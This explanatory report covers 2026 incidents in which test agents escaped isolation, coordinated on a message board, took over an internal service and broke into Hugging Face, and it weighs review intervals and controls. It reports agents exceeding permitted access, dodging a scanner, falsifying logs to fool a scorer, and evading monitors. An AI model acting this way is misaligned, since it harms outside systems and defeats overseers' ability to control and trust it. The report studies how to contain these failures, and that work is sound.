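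## AI agent incidents of 2026 in which review came too late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. They were taking a hacking test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and they left it to look for a way to pass. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. OpenAI did not learn until July 20 that the intruders were probably its own agents.

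As with the trading failures, detailed records let investigators work out who noticed what, and when. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a timeline that is mostly accurate to the minute, and Hugging Face published its own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators working for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found in six days at OpenAI. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence on OpenAI's delays comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

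### From the first alert to the break-in

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. In May, some of them began leaving messages for other agents in an internal service that they all used to fetch software. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed some of the internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service.

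A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the service and it failed late on July 4.

Responders discovered the takeover on July 5 while restoring the service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day, they had rebuilt it and fixed its known weaknesses. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again by a different route just after midnight on July 8, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

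On July 11, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. Within 13 hours, they had administrator access to several of the clusters of machines that run the company's services. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

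Another alert, on July 19, started OpenAI's response. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on July 20 asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the intruder had stolen them, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The table shows the main delays, with times in UTC.

| From | To | Time between |
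|---|---|---|
| Agents gain control of the internal service (June 26, 20:15) | Responders open a security incident (July 5, 19:50) | 9 days |
| The rebuilt service goes online (July 6, 01:16) | Agents reach the internet again (July 8, 00:06) | 47 hours |
| Agents reach the internet again (July 8, 00:06) | An alert starts OpenAI's response (July 19, 12:03) | 11.5 days |
| Agents run a first command on a Hugging Face server (July 11, 16:07) | Agents take their last recorded action (July 13, 14:14) | 46 hours |
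| An alert starts OpenAI's response (July 19, 12:03) | Staff begin stopping the tests (July 19, 17:37) | 5 h 34 min |

### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions in the 108 hours between 02:28 on July 9 and the final action on July 13. The whole group averaged about 160 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds, compared with 1,800 an hour for the single record-cleaning agent in the earlier example.

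The agents took 1,135 actions on July 10 and 7,677 on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A supervisor who set a review interval based on the first day's rate would have had nearly seven times as many actions to check per review on the second. The count fell to 3,892 on July 12, although Hugging Face had not yet cut the agents off. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time early that day, and they don't know why. Part of the slowdown may therefore have been unrelated to anyone's review.

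The count is also incomplete. According to the company, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the count covers only the actions recovered from logs on a sandbox that the intruder used. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents posted on the message board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, or over 500 an hour. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. An equal split of the 17,613 actions would be about 25 per agent, so a reviewer who read one agent's log could have seen very little of the attack.

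Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed. Hugging Face told the magazine that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* adds that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. The response delay therefore lasted until Hugging Face had closed every path.

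Even so, these agents were far slower than Knight's trading software, and people had days to stop them. OpenAI failed to do so for three reasons: it took too long to notice them, it let them continue after noticing them in a review, and it trusted a repair that didn't last.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's alert on July 19 came almost six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, too late for OpenAI to prevent any of the harm there.

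In this attack, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one foothold to administrator access. If stopping them takes five and a half hours after an alert, as it did at OpenAI on July 19, someone would have to review their work at least about every seven hours, and recognise the problem the first time, to prevent that access. Even that would have been too slow to prevent some of the harm. Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after one of its servers first disclosed internal data. The whole attack could have happened between two weekly reviews.

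Within a few hours of the first message on the main message board, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. A supervisor who checked just before the first message and again a day later would have seen separate agents the first time and an organised group the second.

On July 19, after the alert but before staff stopped the tests, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's systems, gained full control of a machine and created an administrator account. An agent solved its assigned hacking task at 17:34. Staff began stopping the tests three minutes later, at 17:37, which is the kind of delay that Wiener warned about.

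OpenAI has since adopted a rule that requires a pause when an alert goes unresolved for 30 minutes. Applied to that day's alert, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the passwords and keys. However, OpenAI wrote the rule for monitors that read an agent's reasoning, and this alert came from an ordinary security tool, so the rule might not have covered it.

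OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the tests. It blocked new launches of the hacking test by July 20 and reported the main family of models shut down by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version still in light use. The response delay was five and a half hours for the tests and ten days for the last version of the model.

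Several of these events fell on weekends. June 27 and July 4 were Saturdays, the break-in ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and July 19 was a Sunday. Four dates are weak evidence of a pattern, and OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing. But agents don't slow down on weekends, so if people review them only on working days, they run unreviewed for three days from Friday to Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

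Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of language models that separate security signals from routine noise. It then used other models to analyse the attack log, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to a model running on its own machines. It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident to avoid adding to the delay.

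### The alert on June 27

The June 27 alert came at most 28 hours after agents had taken control of the internal service. People looked and described what was happening fairly accurately, but they let it continue.

The reviewers had seen the problem and judged it acceptable. If they had reviewed twice as often, they would probably have seen the same facts and made the same judgment the next day.

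OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the responders may have seen an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. They would have had to ask whether the agents were attacking the practice target or the company's own systems. A supervisor who reviews an agent's log similarly needs a written record of which systems the agent is allowed to act on, because without one almost anything the agent does can look like part of the job.

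The agents then had eight more days. On June 29, they gained the lasting ability to run commands of their own on the service.

The responders knew about the message board on June 27, but that knowledge also failed to reach the next review. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on July 5 and 6 didn't know that the board existed or realise how important the communication between agents was. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board during the repair, so either some staff did know about it or the rebuild removed it anyway. Leaders who don't know that agents are cooperating will tend to see a faulty service and repair it. OpenAI did so, and two days later the agents were cooperating again.

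There may have been an even earlier chance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (September 2026), a Reuters story, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent unusual files to its servers as early as May 13. He and other researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what OpenAI had reported.

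Wiedermann-Moeller's argument that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by catching this behaviour in May assumes that someone would have stopped the behaviour after noticing it. An internal team noticed related behaviour around May 26, and responders noticed more on June 27, but the agents continued both times. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's claim that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, because an earlier alert prevents harm only if the people who receive it decide differently. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule may help with that. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

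### Repairs that didn't last

Axios reports that OpenAI believed in early July that it had fixed the problem. There was some evidence for this. On July 6, about twelve hours after the rebuilt service went online, three attempts to reach the internet through it failed. The first successful attempt came 35 hours later.

The environment was probably already unsafe when OpenAI restarted its tests, so this was not a case of an approval going stale. OpenAI relied on agents being unable to get out, but they got out through a different weakness that nobody had known about. Only a search for other weaknesses could have revealed it. Comparing version numbers or giving the approval an expiry date would not have helped, because nothing relevant needed to change.

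Three failed attempts are also very little evidence. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail about one time in twenty. A test would have to be far larger to show whether a repair would hold against a big group of persistent agents. If a repair withstands 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is above 99%. According to Wijk and colleagues, the tests that began that week launched tens of thousands of agents.

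### Runs that didn't start clean

OpenAI gave each agent its own isolated environment, but in this incident agents still inherited things from earlier runs in at least three ways. Supervisors therefore could not safely review each run separately or treat the end of a run as the end of whatever the agent was doing.

Limits on how long an agent could run didn't limit how long the group's project could last, because agents inherited messages. About ten hours after one agent started the main board, a second arrived with the same task. The first gave it a file of research on how to cheat the test, and the second went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Even if a reset wiped an agent's recent memory, the messages it had posted remained.

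On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier runs had left in a storage area, and used them to regain administrator control. These agents had not taken part in the earlier takeover. Stopping the agents that had would not have removed the keys and code, and a new run's log would not have shown them until an agent found them.

OpenAI says the agents that set up the new message board on July 8 ran on a model it had trained while the old board existed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that training to June 11. Deleting the messages in July could not remove what the model had learned from a month of using them. When OpenAI later examined records from one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but the more serious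 kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

This makes it harder to say what stopping the test on June 27 would have achieved. It would have ended a week of activity on the internal service, but the model would still have been in training, and the weakness that agents found on July 8 might still have been there.

To justify assuming a clean start, a company would have to check every place agents can write to, and what its model could do and see during training. The supervisor of the record-cleaning agent has a smaller version of this problem. If yesterday's agent wrote in the database that customers with the same name are duplicates, today's agent may follow that note, even though today's instructions are correct.

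### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most that the models could do. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way. OpenAI reports that in its own preliminary experiments with the instructions and software of its coding product, the tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than 1% of its level in the test. It also reports that when it replayed some of the runs, an automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

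The delays are more likely than the number of incidents to be similar with the product safeguards on. Those safeguards would have prevented some incidents, but they would not have changed how staff judged the June alert or how long staff took to stop a test after the July alert.

The behaviour was also concentrated on tasks that no model at OpenAI has ever solved. The test has 198 of these among its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

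The square-root rule assumes that problems start at a constant rate, but here they didn't. If problems start 47 times as often in one kind of run and do the same harm, then under the rule those runs should be reviewed about seven times as often (the square root of 47). Using a single interval for all runs would mean reviewing solvable tasks too often and impossible ones too rarely. A supervisor can't always tell that a task is impossible, but she can see when an agent has worked for hours without progress, and she could review those runs first.

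### Steps that were acceptable one at a time

On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes earlier trouble that arose when some OpenAI staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and tried to get these private solutions from the test's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model changed the form of the attempt to avoid detection. OpenAI gives this as an example of acceptable-looking steps that add up to an unacceptable result. The model had written, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A person who read the session from the beginning would probably have understood what it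 was doing, but checking one action at a time did not reveal it.

In another case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions to submit publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. A supervisor who checked every half hour would have had at least one chance to stop it.

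OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and closing it did not remove the copies. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak seems to have done little harm, since it contained a method for a contest in which people share their methods. OpenAI would have been just as unable to take it back if it had contained the customer database.

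OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. An approval can therefore lose its effect even if the facts behind it haven't changed. For example, an agent whose supervisor told it at 9:00 never to merge records with different birthdays may no longer follow that rule at 4:00. OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better, and says this kept it within its limits for longer.

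After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and prompt the user to review the work and decide whether it continues. This event-triggered review responds to where a series of actions is heading, so it can react even when no single action would have set off an alarm.

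To test the monitor and the other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The post doesn't give the numbers, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time. The severity judgement is also debatable, because one of the missed actions was a serious near miss for someone deciding how often to review. It was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

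### When the trajectory belongs to a group

A monitor that reads one agent's whole trajectory might still have missed much of the Hugging Face attack, because the plan was spread across many agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. They also found that, of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Someone who had reviewed any of these agents that morning would have seen it working on something else.

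A reviewer of the group would have to read the messages as well as the individual logs. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a reason to escalate an incident. But such a review costs much more than the $50 assumed in the earlier example. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 on computing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. They still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

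Reviews after the fact also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record, so that a command appeared to give a result it had not given. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the test's automatic scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its scorers or monitors see. This seems to conflict with Wijk and colleagues' finding, but OpenAI's statement appears in a discussion that mainly concerns training, so it may refer to different runs. Wijk and colleagues warn that they could have missed more skilful changes.

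### Other cases that came to light late

OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Straits Times. They include activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a site where programmers download software. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. A company can't judge or stop its AI's behaviour without knowing that its AI is responsible, so in such cases the response delay depends on how soon an outsider notices the activity.

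The Australian Medicare portal case also involved long delays. The access happened in June and was discovered in August, and notification followed on September 10. At least a month passed between access and discovery, and at least another ten days before notification. Anyone who had to wait for the notification before acting waited at least ten weeks. An hourly review of the agent's work might have shortened the first delay, but the second began only after someone had discovered the access.

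### Incidents that review caught

Some reviews came in time to limit the damage. OpenAI's staff noticed the long-running model's behaviour during limited use, paused access and restored it after further tests. In July the company reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards by that model since then. In the September incident described at the beginning, the run ended less than three hours after the agent's action. Hugging Face says it found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes.

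Review may not be the only reason for that last result. Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira told Fortune that the intruder ran every destructive command on the company's cloud systems only as a simulation, which reports what a command would do without carrying it out. A less careful group of agents could have destroyed a great deal in the 46 hours after its first command.

Published cases over-represent failures, because a run that someone stops after three minutes seldom leads to a technical report. They can show how a review fails, but not how often. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, or at most about 6%, used the message board. There is no comparable figure for the reviews, because neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators say how many other alerts the on-call staff examined in June and July, how many tests they stopped, or how often they were right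 to let one continue.

The published record also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet. Wiedermann-Moeller discovered the extent of the May probing of Hugging Face four months later, by looking through the evidence on his own. If companies published how many alerts they receive, what they decide and how long they take to stop a run, outsiders could estimate how often review comes too late, at least for problems that someone eventually finds.

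## Controls that make a longer interval safe

A company that can't review its agents more often can change the conditions they work under, so that less can go wrong between reviews. It can keep the environment from changing, limit the damage the agents can do, make their actions easier to undo, or slow them down until people catch up. A second program can also do some of the reviewing, although how much that helps is disputed.

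### Working on a copy

An environment is easiest to keep unchanged when nobody else uses it. Suppose the agent that deletes dormant customer records works all day on a private copy of the database. In the evening, the supervisor compares the copy with the original and accepts or rejects the changes. Until then, a wrong deletion affects nobody, whether the agent made it ten minutes or eight hours earlier.

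Such copies take little time and storage because the software stores only what the agent changes. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system that creates a copy in the same short time regardless of the original's size, then either makes the agent's changes permanent in a single step or discards them. With databases, the harder part is comparing the two versions afterwards. According to *Git4Data* (2026), several commercial services can branch a database almost instantly but can't compare two branches row by row or merge one into the other. Reviewers need both functions, which Git4Data and an older system, DoltDB, provide.

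*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their work 50 times as often. A supervisor who reads only the final version doesn't have to review the abandoned attempts, but she also misses anything forbidden that the agent tried along the way.

The original can change while an agent works on a copy, so someone has to check for outside changes when merging the two. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for coding agents, compares three versions of each file: the one the agent started from, the agent's edited version and the current live one. If the live file hasn't changed since the agent started, the agent's version replaces it. If someone has changed the same lines in an incompatible way, the system cancels the whole merge and lists the conflicting lines. Even when the edits don't overlap, it runs a test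 before changing the live files, because one agent may have renamed a function that another agent's code still calls by its old name.

Cancelling a whole merge because of one conflict can make a long-lived copy useless. In the earlier example, dormant customers come back at a rate of one every four working hours, so on average two of the 4,000 return during an eight-hour day. The chance that at least one returns is 86%, so the system would reject the day's work on most days. A system that compares individual rows could keep the customers who returned and delete the rest, as long as each new order also updates the customer's own row.

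Some conflicts don't appear in the lines or rows that a merge compares. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of one agent repairing a running service while another creates a small trial copy of it. The second agent read the service's settings before the repair, so the trial copy matches a version that no longer runs. The two agents never edited the same object, so an ordinary merge accepts both changes. A reviewer who sees only the merged result would have to work out what each agent assumed, which *CoAgent* argues is usually impossible, even for a language model.

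### Limits on what an agent can lose

A copy doesn't help with work that has to take effect immediately. Suppose an agent handles complaints and can pay refunds. A supervisor reviews its work every four hours and may need another half hour to judge a problem and stop it, so a fault can last four and a half hours. If the agent did nothing but pay refunds, at 1,800 an hour, it would pay 8,100 of them in that time. The limits in the table are invented, and each applies in addition to those above it.

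| Limit | Most refunds before someone stops the agent | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above €200 | 8,100 | €1,620,000 |
| No refund above €50 | 8,100 | €405,000 |
| One refund every three minutes | 90 | €4,500 |
| €1,000 in total until the supervisor renews the budget | 20 | €1,000 |

Only the budget makes the largest loss independent of the review interval. If the supervisor falls ill and nobody reviews the agent for a week, the agent stops when it has used up its €1,000 budget. This works only if she renews the budget after judging the work. If she renews it when she opens the log, the agent can lose another €500 while she reads, and if software renews it every four hours, the loss grows until someone reviews the work. A hundred agents also need one shared budget, because separate budgets of €1,000 allow a total loss of €100,000.

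A budget limits only the actions counted against it. A refund budget, for example, doesn't stop an agent from putting one customer's address in a letter to another. Narrow permissions can prevent this, since an agent that pays refunds may not need to read other customers' addresses. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes writing down everything an application's agents are permitted to do and having separate software enforce those limits, so that they don't depend on an agent's self-restraint.

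People tend to loosen such limits when they become annoying. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let their coding agent run any command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this permits almost anything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent had written a standing permission for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A calculation of the largest possible loss should therefore use the permissions now in force, which may be much wider than those the company began with.

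### Snapshots and holds

If people can easily undo an agent's action, finding it late does less harm. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that software save the state of a system before any destructive action, so that people can restore that state if every earlier safeguard fails.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. If the supervisor returns the customer database at 9:50 to its state at 9:00, she loses fifty minutes of her colleagues' orders. To reverse only the agent's changes, she needs to know which ones they were and what each was based on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record turns out to be wrong, people then have a list of the payments and messages to correct. Few systems seem close to this, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered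 any way to roll back.

Undoing a mistake also requires correcting the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has changed in the world from what it has learned or concluded, and points out that the two can't be rolled back in the same way. If the supervisor restores the database but leaves the agent's notes unchanged, the agent may repeat the mistake. But if the supervisor erases too much, the agent may lose the record of a payment and pay again.

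Software can delay actions that cannot be undone. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's external effects until it has checked the work against the user's current wishes, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. If the check fails, the system discards the held effects and reverses the local changes. Once the system has released an effect, people can only record it or try to compensate for it.

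A hold helps a human reviewer only if it lasts longer than her response delay. With reviews every 30 minutes and 20 minutes for her to judge and act, that delay is between 20 and 50 minutes. A 50-minute hold lets her stop every bad e-mail she recognises, a 35-minute hold half of them, and a 15-minute hold none. If 0.8% of the record-cleaning agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate for its customers' agents, about twelve actions would be on hold at any time. The 50-minute hold would also delay every good e-mail, and the facts behind a held action can change while it waits, as they can with any approval.

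None of this can bring back information that has left the company, so *Parallax* calls for human approval before irreversible outside actions.

### Slowing the agent down

A company can also make the agent stop whenever a set number of its actions are still unchecked. Suppose a supervisor can check 600 actions an hour and the record-cleaning agent can take 1,800. The agent will then work about twenty minutes in every hour. This cuts its output by two thirds, but the backlog can't grow past the set number, even if the supervisor stops early.

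OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts applies the same idea only to suspicious work. Accounts differ on how automatic the pause is, which matters most outside working hours. Fortune (2026) reports that an unresolved alert triggers a pause automatically, and that Anthropic says it has built a similar tool. OpenAI wrote in its August report on the Hugging Face attack that staff who can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes "are expected to pause" the work. Software that would stop a test when nobody answers was still under development.

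Both companies have also paused whole categories of work until they had better oversight. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own agents broke into outside systems. Some of those environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring in early September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI kept a significant number of training and test runs paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

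An agent that waits for approval needs instructions for when nobody answers. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends a time limit on each request, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. Refusing a refund is usually safe, but stopping halfway through combining two customers' records may not be. The trading pauses of 2010 also showed that stopping only some programs can make matters worse.

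A company also has to be able to stop the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings: systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can pause every agent by itself only in a system it governs alone.

### Programs that review agents

Slowing an agent down removes much of the reason for using one, so developers increasingly have a second model review its work. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. The monitor had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. It reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their ending and passed severe cases on to people. OpenAI aimed to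 eventually check actions before they ran.

Until then, the length of the session counts towards the delay. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a two-hour session, the monitor may not see it for nearly two and a half hours.

The monitor caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, plus others they hadn't, but this is weak evidence that it missed little, because employees report only what they notice. Critics asked whether a model would report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company ran several monitors, including older models, and that the most common problem it saw was agents fixated on finishing their tasks.

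OpenAI's coding product already has a reviewer that checks some actions before the agent takes them. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the agent works freely inside a restricted area, called a sandbox, and a separate model called Auto-review approves or refuses any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the remaining three went to a person, whereas all 720 would have gone to a person under manual approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review doesn't look at routine actions inside the sandbox, so the company is relying on the sandbox to contain them.

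Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first check that errs towards blocking the agent's actions, and a slower second check that reconsiders whatever the first blocked. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

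Published error rates for automatic reviewers vary widely. The last column of the table applies each rate to the earlier cost model, in which the best interval between $50 human reviews was 3.2 hours without an automatic reviewer. The calculation assumes that the automatic reviewer immediately stops every problem it catches, that the problems it misses are as harmful as those it catches, and that false alarms cost nothing.

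| Automatic reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked | Best interval between human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% | 10.2 h |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of the same kind | 17% | 0.4% | 7.7 h |
| Auto mode, ambiguous maintenance tasks | 81% | 19.8% | 3.5 h |

The developers reported the figures in the first two rows. OpenAI's false-alarm rate covers only requests to leave the sandbox, while Anthropic's covers 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, so the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

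The last row comes from a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers gave the agent 128 versions of jobs such as cancelling a task or clearing out old files, and varied how specific the instructions were. A language model, with some human checking, judged 142 of the agent's 253 actions to be dangerous. Auto mode let 115 of those dangerous actions through.

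The figures imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the reviewing model. Anthropic lets an agent edit files inside its own project without a check, because people can review and reverse such edits later. The other misses fit a weakness Anthropic had already described. In most of the missed cases it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, an instruction to "clean up the old branches" may or may not include the shared ones. An automatic reviewer may therefore justify a much longer interval when instructions are precise, but almost no extension when they are vague.

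Testing improves these systems. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### What a replay can show

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face runs, and its preliminary finding is that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A replay is weaker evidence than a live test because the agent can't respond to a refusal. Some refusals might have made the agent stop, in which case the replay understates the reviewer's benefit. But these agents were persistent, and OpenAI had already seen another model change its approach after a scanner blocked it. A live agent might have kept trying until it found an action that the reviewer accepted.

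OpenAI also chose runs that it knew had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show how often false alarms would occur. Stopping most agents may also not be enough when they work as a group. If a reviewer had independently stopped nine out of ten of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about 70 would have continued, and any of them could have shared what it found with the rest.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a stronger design to compare automatic reviewers. The agent works on a task for up to 60 steps. When the reviewer blocks a command, the test system reverses it, gives the agent the reason and lets it continue. This can show whether the agent gives up, finds a safe alternative or does the same thing another way.

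Programs can also search old records on a scale that people can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched those transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million for closer examination, which was also done largely by models. Anthropic's staff read 50 transcripts a week in regular monitoring, and at that rate they would have needed about 3,500 years to read the flagged ones. The search could identify cases only after they had happened.

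### Who should approve consequential actions

Some people would require agents to wait for human approval before any action with serious consequences. *Parallax* and AWS both call for human approval of irreversible actions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The best argument for this is that such actions are rare enough for people to review, and even one bad one can't be undone. The drawback is that agents spend time waiting for people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default.

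Others propose that people write the rules and audit the programs that apply them. Their best argument is that people are poor at approving actions one by one. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and only about 17% even early in a session, before many routine requests had dulled their attention. Auto mode, which uses a program to review commands, blocked 89% of them. The disadvantage of relying on audits is that any harmful action the program misses happens immediately, and the program's weaknesses affect every agent it reviews.

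Supporters of human approval can fairly object that the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude's permission requests but 39% of the plans it asks them to approve. They may pay attention when a question seems worth answering, although they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one.

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have helped very little in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. A person who sees the same command as the program, in the same stream of requests, adds almost no protection.

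On this evidence, approving individual commands is hard to justify for work that people can undo. For irreversible actions, human approval is still worth having if the requests are few and the person has evidence that the program lacked. For example, a supervisor who phones a customer before the agent closes his account can learn something that isn't in the agent's log. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this kind of approval, so its results don't show whether it works.

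### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and resist trusting it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and to stop it safely. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

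The article doesn't state how often people must review a system or how quickly a stop must take effect. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have each confirmed it, which amounts to reviewing every action.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that these obligations for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents will not be covered even then. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are high-risk only if they are part of certain regulated products or serve one of the listed purposes, which include education and the administration of justice. An agent that tidies customer records would probably fall outside these categories, however fast it works.

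Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. This resembles the static-environment assumption, except that the check happens before the system goes on sale and its results may have to hold for years. They also warn that the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which industry helps to write and could weaken.

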